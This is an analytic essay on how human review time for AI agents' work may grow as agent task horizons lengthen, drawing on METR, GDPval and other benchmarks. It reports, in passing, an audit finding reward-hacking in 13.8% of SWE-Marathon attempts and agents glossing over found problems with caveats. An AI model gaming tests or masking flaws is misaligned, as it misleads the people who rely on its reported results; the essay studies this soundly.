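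For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons. The results are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times his OpenAI figure of 16 minutes, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times his Google figure. Both are longer than the four hours he reads off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. But even four hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so the gap is large even without the conversion.

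The Google figure comes from a chart released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It finds that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved, which fits a short horizon for unaided work.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicts. *AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and has since revised. Naam estimates that the original version overstates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

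OpenAI's two groups of tasks support him at 80% success but not at 50%. Extending the lines to 80% gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which implies a doubling time of around 19 months. At 50%, the base case was 16 or 17 times OpenAI's horizon in March. By October, that gap had grown to 20 times if the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, or shrunk to 13 times if it doubles every seven.

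The horizons at the two success rates grew at different speeds because the October line is flatter than the March one. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, and a flatter line lowers the 80% horizon. With the steepness fixed at METR's average, both horizons would have grown equally fast. Naam's monthly series is better evidence on the 80% horizon than a line through two points several doublings away, but four months is too short a period to infer a lasting difference in growth with much confidence.

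### Whose hours count

METR expected some gap because Kwa and colleagues measure task length by how long newcomers take. Naam cites an estimate that insiders could be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce his 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold, but only if OpenAI's estimates describe insiders. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take.

For review hours, a gap of this kind is mostly a change of units. Suppose a patch would take a newcomer eight hours to write and a team member two, and reviewing it takes two hours. The review-to-task ratio is 0.25 if task length is measured in the newcomer's hours and 1 if it is measured in the team member's. Using the team member's two hours with the 0.25 ratio in the equation for R would give a review time of half an hour, a quarter of the correct time.

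If agents fail because real work is harder than benchmark work, however, the pieces they finish really are smaller, and a shorter task length is the right input. Lee points out that goals can shift during the work and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI adds that jobs are bundles of tasks that are difficult to separate. Models can write an email in seconds, but they often don't know the sender's schedule or what was said in an earlier conversation.

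One experiment suggests that real difficulty explains part of the gap. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had abandoned promising directions based on poor or synthetic data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

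That verdict didn't rely on estimates of human working time, so slow human comparators can't explain it. But it covers only two cases, and the reviewers knew that the papers were AI-generated and may have preferred their own approach. The questions had also taken experts months, far longer than the tasks in OpenAI's figures, so the experiment is better evidence about open-ended research than about a two-hour programming job.

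It is therefore unknown how much of the 33-fold gap comes from a difference in units. That difference could account for a factor of close to ten, or much less if OpenAI's estimates already describe how long newcomers would take. Expert times for a sample of OpenAI's tasks, from both insiders and outsiders, would help settle this.

### Differences between fields

AI research is only one kind of work. In a 2025 post on domains, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in software, mathematics contests, competitive programming and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Those levels are now out of date, but the comparison with other fields is still useful.

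Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing at similar rates. Clumsy tools may partly explain the shorter horizons. In one benchmark, 75% of failed examples were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured differently, doubled about every 20 months. In a January 2026 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

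In some fields, task length is a poor guide to what agents can do. On video question-answering benchmarks, questions about longer videos were not much harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, even though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. The equation for T is therefore a weak basis for projecting reviews of such work, whatever starting value is used.

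The benchmarks also leave out most of the economy. METR notes that management and nursing are two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its data barely cover the skills they need. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. An organisation projecting its own review hours would do better to measure how long the tasks its staff delegate are than to use OpenAI's figure of two hours or METR's of sixteen.

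### Turning the gap into months

A gap between two horizons can also be expressed as a delay. If both double every D months and one is g times as long as the other, the shorter one is

delay = D × log₂ g

months behind. METR made this kind of comparison for computer use, which it put about 50 times below the leading fields and about two years behind them. With a four-month doubling time, the formula gives 23 months.

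| Comparison | Gap (g) | Doublings | Delay, D = 4 | Delay, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers and insiders, upper estimate | 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| Base case and OpenAI at 50%, October, D = 4 | 20 | 4.4 | 17 months | |
| Base case and OpenAI at 50%, October, D = 7 | 13 | 3.7 | | 26 months |
| Naam's estimate for OpenAI at 80% | 33 | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| Naam's estimate for Google at 80% | 41 | 5.4 | 21 months | 38 months |

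On Naam's figures, agents at OpenAI would reach the benchmark's October 2026 level in June 2028 if horizons double every four months, and in September 2029 if they double every seven. Under steady exponential growth, a 33-fold error postpones the forecast by only two or three years.

That holds only if horizons in real work grow as fast as those on the benchmark. METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real ones every five, the gap doubles every 20 months. If real ones double every seven months, the gap doubles about every nine months. If the 19-month doubling time at 80% success lasted, closing a 33-fold gap would take about eight years.

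The base case uses 50% success, so the gaps of 13 and 20 apply to it. For research work like OpenAI's, the equation for T would start from 2.2 hours in October 2026 instead of 16 hours in April. Unaided agents would then reach 16 hours in about September 2027 if task length doubles every four months, in December 2027 if every five, and in June 2028 if every seven.

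## How review time is derived from task length

The base case's review-to-task ratio of 0.25 was a round number, but the one study that seems to have timed both professional work and its review gives a similar figure. No one seems to have measured how the ratio changes as tasks get longer, though that change matters more to a projection than the ratio itself.

### The GDPval timings

For the 220 public tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average review time of 109 minutes and an average completion time of 404 minutes, a ratio of 0.27. The professionals who supplied the tasks reported the completion times, which other experts in the occupation then checked and corrected. Software logged how long experts spent grading, and the review time counts only the first time each expert graded a given task. At each occupation's median wage, review cost $86 and the work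 cost $361, a ratio of 0.24.

These figures are uncertain. The paper's summary statistics give a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, apparently because they average several experts' estimates. Using that mean lowers the ratio to 0.19. The paper also reports that grading a comparison took "over an hour" on average, but that average may include repeat gradings, when the expert already knew the task.

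Two benchmarks from 2026 give task lengths but no human review times. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), agents fill in audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors document their tests and evidence. Auditors estimated that each workpaper takes 2 to 12 hours to complete manually, excluding review by a senior colleague. The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* are much longer, but tests and AI judges score the results.

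| Source | Task length | Review time | Ratio | What counted as review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, speed analysis | 6.7 hours | 1.8 hours, logged | 0.27 | An expert's first grading of a task |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, summary statistics | 9.5 hours | 1.8 hours, logged | 0.19 | The same |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, average comparison | 6.7 or 9.5 hours | Over 1 hour | Over 0.15 or 0.11 | One ranking of two or more pieces of work |
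| Huang and colleagues | 2–12 hours, estimated | Not timed | None | A senior auditor's review |
| *SWE-Marathon* | 40–400 hours, estimated | No human time given | None | Hidden tests and AI judges |

Software teams review agents' code every day, but the available figures don't measure review time. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff examined 15 code changes by agents and found none ready to merge. They estimated that fixing one would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the human-written tests. Review hours don't include this repair time.

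Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the software analytics company Faros AI showing that median review duration rose 441.5% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. This figure is second-hand and may include time a change spent waiting for a reviewer. In the same data, average review time only about doubled.

In the survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 respondents gave a substantive answer about how coding agents had slowed them down. Of these, 18% mentioned checking the output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved. The answers don't give a ratio of review time to task length.

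### What the GDPval graders did

GDPval's graders did a somewhat different job from the reviewer in the base case. Each received the original request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and justified the ranking in writing. They read at least one more piece of work than someone judging a single result. They also had to learn the task from its documents, while a manager who had assigned it would already know it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that review gets faster as the reviewer becomes more comfortable with the task.

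Ranking reports is easier than certifying them, because an expert can often see that one report is better than another without tracing every figure in either. But a single ranking isn't very reliable, since human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Getting a second independent opinion on every result would double an organisation's review hours.

Review time also depends heavily on how thorough the review is. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged whether an AI agent had completed a task correctly. Of those who looked only at the final output, such as rows in a spreadsheet, 1 of 10 got it right, compared with 4 of 8 who also looked at the agent's steps and 17 of 23 who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request. The groups were small, and participants chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may already have been better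 reviewers.

In an experiment, Lijo varied how many lines AI reviewers could look up while searching short financial briefs for one planted error. They caught 32% of the errors with one line, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, enough to cover the whole brief. Catching the second half of the errors therefore took two thirds of the effort. If human reviewers follow a similar curve, a full check could take three times as long as a quick one on the same piece of work.

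### A range for the ratio at eight hours

Converting GDPval's figures to an eight-hour task changes the ratio of review time to task length only slightly. With any exponent from 0.7 to 1.2, the ratio is between 0.25 and 0.28 using the 6.7-hour average task length, and between 0.18 and 0.20 using the 9.5-hour average.

The ratio depends more on whose hours it uses. GDPval's completion times come from professionals describing their own work, while its graders were new to each task. METR's task lengths are newcomers' times. If a newcomer needs twice as long as the person who normally does the job, GDPval's 0.27 becomes about 0.13 on METR's scale. The graders also took longer because they had to read a competing piece of work. A ratio of 0.1 is therefore plausible for a reviewer who knows the project and has only one result to judge.

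For work where mistakes have serious consequences, the ratio could be well above 0.27. Two independent reviews would bring it to 0.54, and tracing every claim to its source could take as long. A reasonable range for r at eight hours is therefore 0.1 to 0.5, or 48 minutes to four hours of review, and the base case's 0.25 is a sensible middle value. The range is a judgement based on one dataset, and none of the studies measured the ratio for agents' software work.

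Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.5 has a limited effect on dates. This fivefold increase equals 2.3 doublings, so if b is 1 and task length doubles every four months, review time reaches a given number of hours about nine months earlier.

### Three curves through one point

A ratio measured at a single task length doesn't show how review time changes with task length. The next table compares three formulas for review time R given task length T, both in hours. All three give two hours of review for an eight-hour task. The proportional form is R = 0.25 × T. The power law is R = 2 × (T/8)^b, shown with exponents of 0.7 and 1.2. The last form adds a fixed part to a proportional part, R = F + k × T, with F set at one hour and k at one eighth.

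| Form | Review at 8 hours | At 80 hours | At 800 hours | Ratio at 800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 | 20 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Power law, b = 0.7 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 0.06 |
| Power law, b = 1.2 | 2 | 32 | 502 | 0.63 |
| Fixed plus proportional | 2 | 11 | 101 | 0.13 |

For an 800-hour task, the four estimates of review time range from just over a working week to about three months, although they are identical for an eight-hour task. The speedup from using an agent is at most the task time divided by the review time. Lijo puts this maximum at about 3.7 for GDPval. For an 800-hour task, it would be 16 with an exponent of 0.7 and 1.6 with an exponent of 1.2.

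A fixed part is realistic because every review includes some work that hardly depends on task length, such as reading the request, opening the files and getting the software to run. GDPval's average of 109 minutes must include some of this work, but it doesn't show how much.

The fixed part could also mislead anyone who tried to measure the exponent on short tasks. In the fixed-plus-proportional form, the exponent at any given length is

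b = kT ÷ (F + kT)

which is simply the proportional part's share of the review time. In the example it is 0.5 at eight hours, 0.91 at 80 and 0.99 at 800. A researcher who timed reviews of roughly eight-hour tasks would find an exponent of about one half. Extending that power law to 800 hours would give 20 hours of review, when the true figure in this example is 101.

OpenAI could probably estimate b from data it already has. GDPval's 220 public tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, and OpenAI logged the grading times, but the paper's speed analysis uses only averages. If a line were fitted to the logarithm of review time against the logarithm of task length, its slope would be the estimate of b. Half the tasks lie between 2.4 and 10 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.06 in the logarithm of task length. If review times typically varied by a factor of two around the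 line, the standard error of b would be ln 2 ÷ (1.06 × √220), or about 0.04. That error is easily small enough to distinguish a b of 0.7 from a b of 1, though few of these tasks are close to 100 hours long.

### Must checking keep pace with output?

Without measurements, the main case for proportional growth is theoretical. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions. The output grows in proportion to E, and a reviewer has to inspect at least some fraction of it for the check to be meaningful. Verification effort is therefore at least c × E, where the positive constant c depends on how much the reviewer trusts the agent. If the number of decisions grows in proportion to task length, b cannot stay below 1 as tasks get longer.

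Liang also simulated human effort on tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found that it grew almost linearly with the number of decisions, with exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. The simulation assumes that every decision takes a fixed amount of effort to verify, so this result isn't evidence about real reviewers. Liang acknowledges that the linearity comes from the assumptions and that the simulations don't prove the model.

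Longer tasks often don't have proportionally more output to check, although one premise of the derivation is that they do. One *SWE-Marathon* task is to write a hand-optimised program for a custom processor. An expert would need at least 40 hours, but the program passes if it gives correct answers in eight checks and runs in fewer than 1,250 processor cycles.

Large software projects can have the opposite problem, because changes to one component affect others. *SWE-Marathon* cites research showing that development effort grows non-linearly with software size. Suppose effort grows as size to the power of 1.2. If review grows in proportion to size, b is 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83. If reviewers have to check the connection between every pair of components, review grows with the square of size, and b is 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. The second case is extreme, since most components in a well-designed system don't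 interact, but it shows how b could exceed 1.

The more important premise, that reviewers must inspect a constant fraction of the output, doesn't hold for auditors. Huang and colleagues explain that reviewers in audit firms use judgement to decide what to examine, instead of repeating every procedure or checking every cell. The benchmark's grading follows this practice, with an average of ten scored checks per workpaper.

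Such a sample is good enough if the reviewer only needs to estimate the error rate. If 59 randomly chosen items contain no error, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all items are wrong, whether there are 1,000 items or 100,000. The estimate therefore takes about the same time however long the task was. But a reviewer who needs to find a single fatal mistake, with no idea where it is, has only a 10% chance of finding it by inspecting 10% of the work. To keep that chance constant, the reviewer must inspect the same fraction of a longer task, so Liang's bound holds in this case.

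Trust can also change the constant c. Liang argues that the experience needed to learn how far to trust an agent is proportional to E, but that experience carries over to later tasks, so it doesn't have to be gained again in every review. In Liang's simulation, the most capable agent has a verification cost of 0.02 per decision, compared with 0.05 for the others. If each new generation of agents earned more trust, review hours would rise more slowly over the years than b = 1 predicts, even though a task twice as long would still take twice as long to review at any given time.

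Liang has another argument for linear growth, based on how errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of success, an agent completes 100 steps without error only 36.6% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person has to intervene every 22 steps, so the number of interventions grows in proportion to the length of the task.

That follows if reliability per step stays the same, but agents working at their 50% horizon on longer tasks must have become more reliable per step. On Liang's assumption of independent steps, the number of stretches at 80% reliability that make up a task at the 50% horizon is always

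ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 = 3.1

whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The reviewer would need about three checkpoints in either case, but each would cover a hundred times as much work in the longer task. Total review time would grow proportionally only if the time per checkpoint grew with the amount of work it covered, which again depends on how much of the work the reviewer has to inspect.

Lijo's model of checking, in which a worker weighs checking time against the loss from a missed defect, gives an economic reason for an exponent below 1. Suppose half of all drafts contain a defect, which takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and that missing it loses 600 minutes later. The best checking time is then about 20 minutes. For a task ten times as long, suppose a defect takes ten times as long to find and repair. If the loss from a missed defect also rises tenfold, the best checking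 time is 204 minutes, so it grows in proportion to task length. If the loss stays at 600 minutes, the best checking time is 80 minutes, and the exponent is about 0.6.

The saving in review time leaves more defects in the drafts. In the 80-minute case, 10% of drafts still contain a defect after review, compared with 0.8% for the shorter task. An organisation that measured only its review hours would see a low exponent and might mistake it for efficiency.

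Liang expects the sharp division between linear effort and constant effort to be the prediction "most likely to be wrong". Human effort could grow slightly slower than linearly on tasks with a clear hierarchy, because one high-level decision settles many smaller ones, and agents that learn during a task could reduce it much further. An exponent of 1 is therefore a reasonable default for work in which a serious error could be anywhere. Values down to 0.7 suit work that reviewers can sample, and values up to 1.2 allow for connections between parts, though none of these numbers comes from timed reviews.

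### Long tasks judged by tests

Liang accepts that machine-checkable criteria could keep verification time constant as tasks get longer, and *SWE-Marathon* comes close to this for some very long tasks. One task is to build a tool that helps programmers write Java code, and 68,186 automatic tests compare the result with an existing tool. Another is to rewrite the server-management system Kubernetes in a different programming language, and about 3,600 tests check the result. For some tasks that include a user interface, an AI agent operates the finished program and scores its design. Once the tests and any such agent are set up, scoring another attempt takes almost no human time.

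But people have to build the tests first. Each *SWE-Marathon* task has a reference solution written by a human, so someone has already done the work once. Reviewers also run usually three trial attempts with agents and read the logs to see whether failures come from the agent or from a faulty task. A separate agent looks for ways to cheat, and the task's builders fix any they confirm. Even after these precautions, an audit found reward-hacking behaviour in 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts.

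The number of hours per attempt depends on how often people reuse the tests. *SWE-Marathon* ran 65 attempts at each task. If building one task and its tests took 200 hours, for example, that would be about three hours per attempt. A company that wanted the software built only once would have to put all 200 hours into a single result, and the agent would have nothing left to do because the reference solution would already be the software the company wanted. Automatic tests can therefore keep review hours low in training, in benchmarks, and in projects that copy the behaviour of existing software. They help less with new, one-off work, which has no existing answer to compare against.

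Work can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers to review agent-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The study covered 95 tasks and five models, and reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. METR adjusted the results for how often maintainers rejected the original human-written changes.

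The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do. Even so, tests can only filter out work that clearly fails, and a person still has to read what passes. The agents were also making ordinary code changes, far smaller than *SWE-Marathon*'s projects, where tests can miss more.

### AI help for reviewers

AI tools could also make human reviewers faster. Suppose they halve the review-to-task ratio every A months, where m is again the number of months since April 2026. Review hours are then

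R = 2 × (T/8)^b × 2^(−m/A)

The middle factor doubles every D/b months as tasks get longer, and the last factor halves every A months. Review hours stay flat only if the two cancel out, which requires

**A = D/b**

| Exponent | Required A if D = 4 | Required A if D = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.7 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |

If AI help improves more slowly than this, review hours still double every 1 ÷ (b/D − 1/A) months. For example, if b = 1, tools that halved review time every year would lengthen the doubling time from four months to six, or from seven months to about 17.

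Keeping review hours flat would soon require experts to review very quickly. In the base case, task length doubles every four months and reaches 1,024 hours in April 2028. If a review still took four hours, the expert would have to judge each hour of work in 14 seconds.

Measured gains are far below that rate. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) found that experts using AI spent about 23% less time on GDPval tasks than those working without it. That figure covers the whole job, including prompting, waiting, review and correction, and does not isolate review time. Even if review time fell by the same 23%, that would be 0.38 of a halving. At b = 1 and a four-month doubling time, growth in task length would cancel that saving in a month and a half.

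Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 professionals, three on each of 16 tasks. Using AI to assist with parts of the work improved efficiency by 24.3%, but handing work over to AI slowed people down by 17.7%, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. A projection of review hours also assumes that people hand work over, though agents have improved a good deal since the study and the slowdown may no longer apply. Neither study tracks how the gains change over time, so neither provides a value for A.

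AI can also review the work. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same completed workpapers and asked them to find and correct the errors. Before this review, 28.9% of the workpapers passed every check. Claude Opus 5.5 raised that to 62.2%, while the other nine models raised it to between 33% and 47%. Some workpapers were worse after review.

That improves quality, but it doesn't necessarily save the senior auditor much time. After the best AI review, 38% of workpapers still had at least one error, and the auditor wouldn't know which ones. The tool would save time if it also showed where errors were likely to remain. The way agents write can add to review time. The auditors found agents' workpapers harder to review because they described methods at too much length and left the conclusions unclear.

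AI may be able to take over much of the review when the reviewer only has to rank results. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between experts. Zeinali and colleagues used a different AI judge, which matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. If developers accepted that level of agreement for training, human review hours per ranking could fall almost to zero in one step instead of halving gradually. But Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider their GDPval grader a full substitute for experts, and a similar rate of agreement on rankings doesn't show that it would catch a single error that makes a result unusable.

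When deciding whether to accept work, a person accountable for the outcome may still have to do some of the review. If that part took a tenth of the original review time, AI could reduce review hours at most tenfold. With b = 1 and task length doubling every four months, longer tasks would fully offset this reduction in 13 months.

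## What failed attempts add to review hours

An expert who rejects an agent's work has spent time reviewing it without getting anything usable. This happens often in the base case, because agents working at their 50% horizon fail about half the time. How much those failures add to review hours depends on what the expert does next and whether an agent that has failed once is likely to fail again.

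### Trying again or doing the work by hand

If the expert sends rejected work back until an attempt is good enough, an accepted result takes R/p review hours on average, as long as attempts are independent. The first review always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1/p. The average is 2R at a success rate of 50% (4 hours in the running example) and 1.25R at 80% (2.5 hours). Some tasks take longer than average. At a 50% success rate, one task in eight still has no acceptable result after three reviews.

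The expert could instead do the task by hand after the first rejection. The expected expert time, including that work, is then

R + (1 − p)T

which is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours in the example, against 8 hours without the agent. Delegation saves time only while **R/T is below p**. Retrying until something passes has the same break-even point, because R/p is less than T exactly when R/T is less than p.

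Patwardhan and colleagues use a more general formula for GDPval. If the expert allows n attempts before taking over, the expected time is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)^n)/w + (1 − w)^n × T

where M is the time the model takes and w is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work to a professional's. With M at zero and w equal to p, this becomes R + (1 − p)T for a single attempt and approaches R/p as n grows.

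Based on GDPval's timings, a model must win about 27% of the time for the expert to break even. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so retrying until it won would have taken the expert more than twice as long as doing the tasks by hand. OpenAI's o4-mini won 29.1% of the time and barely saved any time. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and made the expert 1.12 times as fast with one attempt and 1.39 times as fast with unlimited retries.

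Beating a professional is a stricter standard than being usable, though, and the standard an organisation sets can affect review hours as much as the model it chooses. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If that held for all its losses, about 82% of GPT-5's work would be fit to use, and an accepted result would take 2.2 hours of review instead of 4.7.

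The comparison also leaves out review of the professional's own work, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If the professional's work needs the same review as the agent's, the task takes T + R without an agent, and delegation saves time as long as R/T is below p/(1 − p). At 50% success, this raises the limit on R/T from 0.5 to 1.

They also think their formula underrates the model, partly because a professional would improve the prompt after each failure. Rejecting bad work may be quicker than accepting good work, since a reviewer can stop at the first fatal error. If rejecting took one hour in the running example and accepting took two, each accepted result at a 50% success rate would take 3 hours of review instead of 4.

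### Why another attempt may not help

The formula R/p assumes that a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's runs of GPT-5 contradict this, since about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon had the same result in every run, with half of those always succeeding and half always failing. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time.

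The next table covers 240 such tasks, with each attempt taking two hours to review. Agents always succeed on 80 of the tasks, never succeed on another 80, and have a 50% chance on each attempt at the remaining 80. The last column shows the results if every attempt at all 240 tasks had an independent 50% chance of success.

| Attempt | Reviews | Newly accepted results | Review hours per new result | If attempts were independent |
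|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 240 | 120 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 120 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Third | 100 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Fourth | 90 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Half the results pass on the first attempt either way, so the problem isn't visible yet. By the fourth attempt, the expert has spent 1,100 hours on review and accepted 155 results, an average of 7.1 hours per accepted result, and 85 tasks remain unfinished. Agents will never finish 80 of those tasks, so retrying until success would add review hours indefinitely.

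After one rejection, the next attempt has a one in six chance of succeeding. That is below the review-to-task ratio of 0.25, so the expert saves time on average by taking over immediately. One attempt, followed by manual work if it fails, takes the expert an average of 6 hours per task. Allowing a second attempt raises the average to 6.3 hours. If attempts were independent, a second one would lower it to 5 hours. At a review-to-task ratio of 0.1, a second attempt saves time on average and a third roughly breaks even.

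The formula R + (1 − p)T still holds because it depends only on how often the first attempt succeeds, so it is the safer of the two for a projection.

GPT-5 is not unusual. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every set of repeated runs in METR's data and found that in 83% of the sets, every run had the same outcome. They had expected about 60% if runs were independent, which is already high because many of the tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model.

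*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a further analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría, which estimates the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. That length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the chance of failure per minute were constant, so successes evidently cluster on certain tasks.

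All these figures come from agents that started each attempt from scratch with the same instructions. A reviewer who explains what was wrong gives the agent new information, so real second attempts should do better than METR's repeated runs, though none of the data show by how much.

Clustered failures would add less review time if people could spot the hopeless tasks in advance. Leaving out the 80 tasks that agents never finish would raise first-attempt success from 50% to 75% and cut review to 2.7 hours per accepted result. Agents don't seem to be much help in spotting these tasks. Researchers at Princeton found that agents' stated confidence has come closer to their actual accuracy, but that their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has stagnated. They also found that agents often fail to repeat a success, which matters for the tasks that agents have an even chance of finishing.

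### Tasks of a fixed length get cheaper to review

The base case keeps success at 50% by making tasks longer as agents improve. If an organisation kept giving agents eight-hour tasks instead, fewer attempts would fail. The size of that reduction depends on how the success rate changes with task length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve than METR's. Suppose that a task is a long chain of steps, that failing any step ruins it, and that the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. Statisticians call such a chance a constant hazard. Success then falls as radioactive material decays, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

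p = 2^(−T/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. On METR's logistic curve, the ratio is 0.25 when the steepness β is 1.

Some recent models have flatter curves than that. METR's March note implies an 80% horizon of little more than an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of 0.6. The next table shows the chance of success on an eight-hour task under each assumption. The last two columns compare review hours per accepted result for that task and for a task at the agent's horizon, assuming b = 1 and independent attempts.

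| Horizon (hours) | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Review, 8-hour task | Review, task at horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 67% | 60% | 2.8–3.3 | 8 |
| 32 | 84% | 80% | 70% | 2.4–2.9 | 16 |
| 64 | 92% | 89% | 78% | 2.2–2.6 | 32 |
| 128 | 96% | 94% | 84% | 2.1–2.4 | 64 |

On every curve, an accepted eight-hour result takes fewer review hours as agents improve. The saving is small because even a perfect agent's work would still need one two-hour review. Total review per accepted result rises eightfold in the last column only because the tasks get longer.

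The β of 0.6 is probably too pessimistic. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the logistic curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A constant hazard may be too optimistic because it predicts almost no failures on short tasks.

Based on these percentages, an organisation might save review time by dividing projects up. With a 128-hour horizon, one 128-hour task takes 64 hours of review per accepted result, while sixteen eight-hour tasks take 33 to 38 hours in total. But someone has to specify the sixteen pieces and check that they fit together, which may take more time than dividing the project saves. Many long projects can't be divided this way.

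Fergus Hamilton challenged Ord's constant-hazard model by fitting METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change during a task. He found that the hazard falls as agents progress, and Ord accepted this in 2026. If the hazard does fall, agents would do better on very long tasks than Ord's model predicts, and worse on short ones.

Zhao argues that such curves can't establish whether the hazard falls within individual tasks. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail the harder ones more often, so the longest tasks they complete are mostly easy for their length. The overall curve then seems to show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

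Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao found no evidence in such runs that the hazard falls within a task, and for the five most capable models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that it rises. The result rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao discloses in the preprint that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the results personally.

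If agents fail mostly near the start, an expert could check the early stages and abandon bad attempts without reviewing them in full. If failures build up towards the end, an early check would catch few of them. For the eight-hour task in the table, the choice of curve changes review time per accepted result by less than half an hour at most of the horizons.

### Where longer tasks stop saving time

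When b is 1, the review-to-task ratio stays at 0.25 and delegation at 50% success keeps saving expert time however long tasks get. If b is above 1, the ratio rises until it reaches the success rate. For b = 1.2, the break-even length follows from

0.25 × (T/8)^0.2 = 0.5

which gives T/8 = 2⁵ = 32, or **T = 256 hours**. Reviewing such a task takes 128 hours. Doing the rejected half by hand adds another 128 hours per task on average, so the expert spends 256 hours either way. Horizons in the base case reach this length in August 2027 if they double every four months, and in August 2028 if they double every seven.

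Small changes in the assumptions move this limit enormously. In general it is

T = 8 × (p/r)^(1/(b − 1))

where r is the ratio for an eight-hour task. With b at 1.1 instead of 1.2, the limit is about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. With b at 1.3 it is 81 hours. If b is 1.2 but the ratio at eight hours is 0.4, the limit drops to 24 hours, and if the ratio is 0.1 it rises to 25,000. Without a measured value of b, the 256-hour figure is only an illustration.

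Further progress would still be useful after agents reach the limit, because the limit applies to tasks at the 50% horizon and an organisation could choose shorter tasks with a higher chance of success. On the constant-hazard curve with b = 1.2, agents with a 1,024-hour horizon would save expert time on tasks of up to about 720 hours. This maximum task length would keep growing, but more slowly than the horizon.

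Experts can also often repair rejected work instead of starting again. If repair takes half as long as the whole task, the expected expert time is R + (1 − p)T/2. At 50% success, delegation then saves expert time until the review-to-task ratio reaches 0.75. With b = 1.2, the ratio reaches that level for tasks of about 1,900 hours, compared with a limit of 256 hours when experts start again.

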